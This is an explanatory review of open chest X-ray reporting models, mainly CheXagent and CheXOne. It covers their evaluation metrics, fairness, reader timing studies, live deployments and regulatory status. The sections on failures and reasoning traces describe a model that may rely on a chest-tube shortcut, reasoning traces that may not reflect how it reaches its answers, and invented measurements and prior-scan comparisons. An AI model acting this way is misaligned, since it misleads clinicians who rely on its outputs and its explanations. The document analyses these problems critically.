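All six metrics treat one radiologist's report as the correct answer, even though another radiologist might describe the same X-ray differently. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) examines how the choice of reference report affects evaluation. It tests CheXOne, which outside researchers can run because its weights are public.

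Zhang and colleagues tested CheXOne against only two proprietary models, GPT-4V from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024. Their results therefore cannot show whether a small specialist model still beats the best general models of late 2026.

### Known failures

Zhang and colleagues also used GREEN, a metric based on a language model, to count errors in 100 reports. CheXOne's reports averaged 1.54 false findings, 2.22 missed findings and 2.35 findings that matched the radiologist's. MedGemma's averaged fewer false findings (1.04) but more missed ones (2.76).

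The group argues that CheXOne's balance suits a first examination because a radiologist can check anything suspicious. This is reasonable, but checking takes time, and Langlotz makes the same complaint about detection software.

In an automated check, only 17.3% of the medical terms in CheXOne's reasoning traces also appeared in the radiologist's report, although this was the highest score of the four models tested. The other terms were not necessarily invented, because a report leaves out many of the steps behind its conclusions.

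The first CheXagent frequently gave a distance as 3.5 cm, whatever the X-ray showed. The January 2024 version of *CheXagent* explains that the group had not designed the model to estimate distances. An invented but plausible measurement is dangerous because a busy reader may not question it.

The model also referred to earlier scans it had not been given, probably because the reports it was trained on often mentioned such scans. CheXOne made only 0.02 unsupported comparisons per report in the GREEN test, but attending radiologists in the group's reader study still complained about comparisons with earlier scans in its drafts.

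The group tested the first CheXagent for fairness by asking it whether X-rays showed cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). It did better for men than for women, and better for patients over 65 than for younger ones. Among racial groups, it did best for Black patients and worst for Asian patients.

These differences are worth following up, but the test had only 159 patients, of whom 14 were Black and 30 were Asian. If a model is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on 14 patients has a margin of error of about 21 points. The researchers resampled the data 2,000 times to balance the racial groups, but that can't make up for having so few patients. The results can't establish which racial group the model performs best for. Chen and colleagues did not report a similar test for the second CheXagent, nor did Zhang and colleagues for CheXOne.

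A model can also score well on average by using a shortcut Langlotz warns about, detecting the chest tube instead of the pneumothorax. Suppose a test has 50 patients with a pneumothorax, 40 of whom already have a tube, and 50 patients with neither. A model that only detects tubes would miss all ten untreated patients but still get 90% right, which is better than the second CheXagent's 87% on SIIM.

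Chen and colleagues give a single score for SIIM, combining patients with and without chest tubes. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, CheXOne locates a pneumothorax and mentions a chest tube in its reasoning. The model may have relied on the tube, and a separate score for patients without tubes would help show whether it relies on them.

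## What happened when radiologists used and graded the models

The group ran a reader study for each of its three models because hospitals can't tell from benchmark scores whether a draft report saves any work. In these studies, radiologists read cases or graded reports under set conditions.

For the January 2024 version of *CheXagent*, five radiologists compared text from the first CheXagent with text by a physician. They graded both for completeness, correctness and conciseness on 20 cases for each of two tasks. CheXagent was about level with the physician at summarizing written findings, but the physician was better at writing findings from the X-ray.

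Writing findings is harder than summarizing because the model has to read the image itself. The comparison was also a little unfair to CheXagent, since physicians often mentioned earlier scans that the model did not have. With 20 cases per task, the radiologists could easily have missed a small difference between the model's summaries and the physicians'.

### Timing the drafts

For the second CheXagent and CheXOne, the group also used software to record how long readers took to finish their reports. Each reader saw a chest X-ray, the reason for the exam, and either a draft report or an empty text box. Residents wrote some reports from scratch and wrote others by editing the model's drafts. Attendings edited drafts by residents and drafts by the model, without knowing which was which.

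| | Second CheXagent | CheXOne |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 4 residents, 4 attendings | 5 residents, 6 attendings |
| Cases | 50 | 80 |
| Resident writes from scratch | 156.4 s | 178.6 s |
| Resident edits the model's draft | 99.9 s | 64.9 s |
| Attending edits a resident's draft | 83.0 s | 61.2 s |
| Attending edits the model's draft | 79.7 s | 68.3 s |
| Model's drafts that attendings edited for content | 51.3% | 47% |

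Residents saved 36% of their time with CheXagent and 64% with CheXOne. Savings this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the better model may not account for all of the improvement between the two studies. The studies used different residents and cases, and the residents in the CheXOne study were slower when writing from scratch.

Each resident in the CheXOne study wrote 20 reports and edited 20 drafts, but Zhang and colleagues also say they assigned 20 cases to each reader, so residents may have seen the same X-rays twice. If they did, they would probably have been faster the second time, with or without a draft.

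The biggest problem with the time savings is that residents typed their reports into an empty text box. Many radiologists dictate instead, often into a template that already contains the standard phrases. That is usually faster than typing, so a draft would save less time. Chen's and Zhang's teams both want future studies to compare their drafts with dictated reports.

The drafts seem to have helped more with writing than with reading the image. Attendings said CheXagent's drafts made writing more efficient in 61.3% of cases, compared with 70.0% for residents' drafts. They said either kind of draft helped them interpret the X-ray in only 7.5% of cases.

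### Were the reports as good?

In a blinded test, attendings compared CheXOne's draft with a resident's report on the same X-ray. They preferred CheXOne's draft in 30% of cases, preferred the resident's report in 45%, and called the two comparable in 25%. Zhang and colleagues therefore report that CheXOne's drafts were "comparable to or better than resident-written reports in 55% of cases". Counted the same way, the residents' reports were comparable or better in 70% of cases.

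Residents therefore won more often than CheXOne. If all six attendings completed their 20 comparisons, they chose the resident 54 times and CheXOne 36 times, with 30 ties. A gap of that size could be due to chance, so the test doesn't firmly establish that residents write better reports. The result is impressive even without the 55% figure, because it shows that a small open model can compete with residents.

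The results also don't rule out that attendings took longer over the model's drafts. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in time, but a small study can easily miss a real one. Their averages and standard deviations give a rough 95% confidence interval of 4 seconds faster to 19 seconds slower with CheXOne's drafts. At the slow end, attendings would need about 30% more time.

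Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the residents' time savings did not create extra work for attendings. But the attendings edited CheXOne's own drafts, and the group didn't time the full sequence, in which a resident edits the draft and an attending then reviews it. Residents might pass on cleaner reports, or they might trust the model and pass on its mistakes.

Attendings edited the content of 47% of CheXOne's drafts to fix problems such as a missed finding or the wrong severity. This is only slightly better than the second CheXagent's 51.3%, even though CheXOne scored much higher on benchmarks. However, attendings also edited the content of 45% of residents' drafts, so frequent corrections are normal in this work. They left 25% of CheXOne's drafts and 30% of residents' drafts unchanged.

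Attendings also rated how well each draft addressed the reason for the exam, on a scale from −10 to 10. CheXOne's drafts averaged 4.80 and the residents' 5.15. In the earlier study, CheXagent's averaged 4.56 and the residents' 5.63. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Neither timing study measured the accuracy of the finished reports. The group recorded times, edits and opinions, but didn't use an independent reference standard to count the abnormalities the reports missed. A resident who finishes in 65 seconds may have saved typing or may have looked at the X-ray less carefully, and the studies can't distinguish between the two.

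All three studies also used cases from MIMIC-CXR, which supplied much of the models' training data. The test cases were separate, but the models had learned report style from the same source, so radiologists elsewhere might need to edit the drafts more. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their study was small and simulated an academic workflow, and they call for larger studies at several hospitals.

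### What the reasoning traces add

CheXOne can also show its reasoning, which could help a radiologist check an answer. Zhang and colleagues first tested the traces automatically on 500 questions. A program extracted the clinical entities (such as findings, devices and parts of the body) from each trace and from the radiologist's report, then calculated a factuality score:

*factuality* = entities in both the trace and the report / all entities in the trace

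CheXOne scored 0.173, with ChestX-Reasoner close behind. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low number to how much radiologists' reports leave out.

That is a fair explanation, but the score can also be too high. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about a PICC line, a thin tube that runs from the arm into a large vein. According to the report, the tip is in the right internal jugular vein, in the neck, but the trace puts it in the superior vena cava, near the heart, where it normally belongs. "PICC line" and "tip" match, so two of the three entities shown for the trace count as supported, even though the trace has the wrong location. A doctor who relied on this trace could leave the tube in the wrong vein.

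Five radiologists were more positive after reviewing 250 X-rays with CheXOne's traces and answers. They rated whether each trace described the image accurately and whether it supported the answer, again from −10 to 10, where 5 means "agree". The averages were 4.9 for accuracy and 4.3 for support. These ratings are better evidence of accuracy than the automated score because the radiologists could see the X-rays. Zhang and colleagues report them only for CheXOne, so it is hard to tell whether another model's traces would have scored as well.

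In the second rating, which Zhang and colleagues call "causal support", a radiologist can judge whether the written argument leads to the conclusion, but not whether the model used that argument to reach its answer. Only an experiment on the model can show that. If CheXOne relied on the chest-tube shortcut but wrote a sensible paragraph about the edge of the collapsed lung, a radiologist could reasonably give the trace full marks.

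CheXOne's training adds to this concern because the model learned from reasoning traces written to fit known answers and was not rewarded for the reasoning itself.

The group also measured self-consistency, which is how often CheXOne reaches the same answer when it writes different traces. They ran each question eight times and calculated:

*self-consistency* = 1 − entropy / log *K*

*K* is the number of options, and entropy measures how spread out the answers are. Eight identical answers score 1. With four options, six answers of A and two of B score about 0.59. CheXOne scored highly, which is useful because a radiologist wouldn't want a different diagnosis each time. But a model that always chose A would get a perfect score. If the answer stays the same whatever the trace contains, the trace may even have little influence on it.

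The best evidence that the reasoning traces improve CheXOne's answers is that its accuracy on ReXVQA rose from 94.7% to 96.2% when it wrote one before answering. That eliminated more than a quarter of its errors but slowed its responses. The comparison slightly favors reasoning, because the reinforcement learning stage always asked for it, so CheXOne had less practice at answering directly.

A better test would change a trace partway through, for example by moving a finding from the left lung to the right, and let the model continue. If the answer rarely changed, the trace would be a poor guide to how the model reached that answer. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test. Until someone runs one, radiologists can use a trace as a list of claims to check against the image, but shouldn't treat it as a record of how the model decided.

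### Draft reports in live care

Other groups have tested draft reports from different models on real patients. Northwestern Medicine, a health system in Illinois, built its own model and added it to the reporting software its radiologists already used. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using the model's drafts with 11,980 from before they started using it. About four-fifths were chest X-rays.

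The average time fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. These radiologists worked without residents and normally dictated their reports. A control group of colleagues who didn't use the model showed no similar improvement, so the change probably wasn't caused by something that sped up the whole department.

Huang and colleagues also checked quality more directly than the Stanford group did. Reviewers examined 800 studies without knowing whether the radiologist had used a draft, and found no difference in accuracy. The proportion of reports that needed an addendum (a correction or addition to the signed report) was 0.14% with the model and 0.13% before it. These similar rates are reassuring, but they don't include errors that nobody noticed.

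The study was not randomized. Radiologists chose when to open the template containing the draft, so they may have used it more often for X-rays that suited it. The estimated average time saving of 29 seconds is also uncertain, by about 21 seconds either way.

In a study at three Chinese hospitals, Bai, Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists to work with or without drafts from a model called Janus-Pro-CXR (*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, 2026). For each of 296 patients, one radiologist from each group wrote a report, and a senior radiologist then reviewed both.

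Reports took 120.6 seconds with the drafts, 18.3% less than the 147.6 seconds they took without them. Bai and colleagues estimate that a radiologist who reads 200 chest X-rays in a day would save 90 minutes. Experts also gave the AI-assisted reports slightly higher quality scores, averaging 4.36 out of 5 against 4.12. But the study excluded patients with earlier chest X-rays, and radiologists often compare scans over time, which is still difficult for models.

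Readers in the live studies saved 27 to 29 seconds per report, while residents saved 57 seconds with the second CheXagent and 114 with CheXOne. Better models or less experienced readers may explain some of this gap, but it is also consistent with the concern about typing. A hospital planning to use CheXOne should probably expect a saving closer to 15% or 20% than to 64%, at least until someone tests it in routine work.

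Bai and colleagues did not include CheXagent in their live study. They say other specialist models lacked public weights or code, or needed more graphics memory than a standard workstation has. The weights of the second CheXagent were public, and the model has only 3 billion parameters, but Janus-Pro-CXR has 1 billion and runs on a laptop.

### Do drafts influence the reader?

A draft can do harm by making a radiologist less likely to notice something the model missed, or by leading them to report something that isn't there.

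The Chinese study provides some evidence that AI drafts change radiologists' diagnoses. Radiologists who had the drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, compared with 36.1% for those who didn't. Both groups read X-rays from the same 296 patients, so the drafts seem to have led to about 48 extra diagnoses.

Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts gave junior radiologists the confidence to turn a tentative observation into a definite diagnosis. This would make the reports more accurate only if the patients had pneumonia. The study used reports signed by senior radiologists as its reference, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge is an imperfect standard. Readers in *CheXthought* also agreed poorly on pneumonia, so it is especially hard to tell whether the drafts made the radiologists' diagnoses more or less accurate.

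The Northwestern study shows how a draft could be falsely reassuring. Huang and colleagues used the text of the drafts to flag unexpected pneumothoraxes that needed urgent attention, running the system in the background without alerting doctors. The system caught 24 of 33. In the cases it missed, the model's draft typically stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. Radiologists had reported all 33, but they read most of the X-rays in this part of the study without drafts, so it is unknown whether they would have caught the missed cases after reading a reassuring draft.

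The CheXOne study also contains a small sign that residents may have trusted the model's drafts too much. Residents spent 64.9 seconds editing the drafts, slightly less than the 68.3 seconds attendings spent, though trainees would normally need more time than experts to check an X-ray. With the second CheXagent, residents had taken about 20 seconds longer than attendings. The newer drafts may simply have been easier to edit.

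The Stanford group could test this by putting known errors into some drafts and counting how many the radiologists correct. A second group of radiologists would read the same X-rays without drafts, to show how often they miss those findings anyway. Neither the Stanford timing studies nor the Northwestern and Chinese studies did this.

In a South Korean study of 758 chest X-rays, five radiologists saved an average of 14 seconds per image and detected certain findings more often when they had draft reports from a model called AIRead, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*. The Stanford group could use this design for CheXOne, since measuring both detection and speed is more useful than measuring speed alone.

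### Clinical use and regulation

There is no public record of a regulator clearing CheXagent or CheXOne, or of a hospital using either model in routine patient care. All the evidence from radiologists about the two models comes from simulations.

Cognita, a startup founded by Stanford researchers, is the company most closely connected to the Stanford models. Its chief executive, Louis Blankemeier, co-authored both versions of the CheXagent paper. He also led the team that commercialized Stanford research on vision-language models, according to Entrepreneur Loop's *Radiology Partners Seals $80 Million Radiology AI Acquisition With Stanford-Founded Cognita Imaging*. Nothing public shows that Cognita's product is built on CheXagent, so the product's results aren't evidence for the Stanford models.

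Radiology Partners, a large US radiology practice, bought Cognita in late 2025 through its technology division, Mosaic Clinical Technologies. Cognita's models were already part of Mosaic Drafting, which drafts preliminary results from X-rays and head CT scans for physicians to confirm, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners, Mosaic acquire Cognita Imaging*. Mosaic says its own tests of Cognita's chest X-ray model showed an 18% gain in efficiency and 16% to 65% better detection of certain findings (AuntMinnie, *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation*). These figures come from the company selling the product, though the efficiency gain is close to those in the live studies.

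The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave that model a breakthrough device designation in March 2026. The designation gives the company prioritized contact with the agency about clearance, according to Mosaic Clinical Technologies' announcement, but does not grant clearance. Palmer (2026) reported in STAT News that the FDA had given a second system for drafting chest X-ray reports the same status, and that the technology is challenging the usual ways of validating and regulating devices. A third company announced a designation for its drafting software in late November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

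The FDA has cleared at least one chest X-ray product derived from a foundation model, Hall reported in September 2026 (*Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). The software finds and marks abnormalities such as lung nodules and pneumothoraxes, and the radiologist writes the report.
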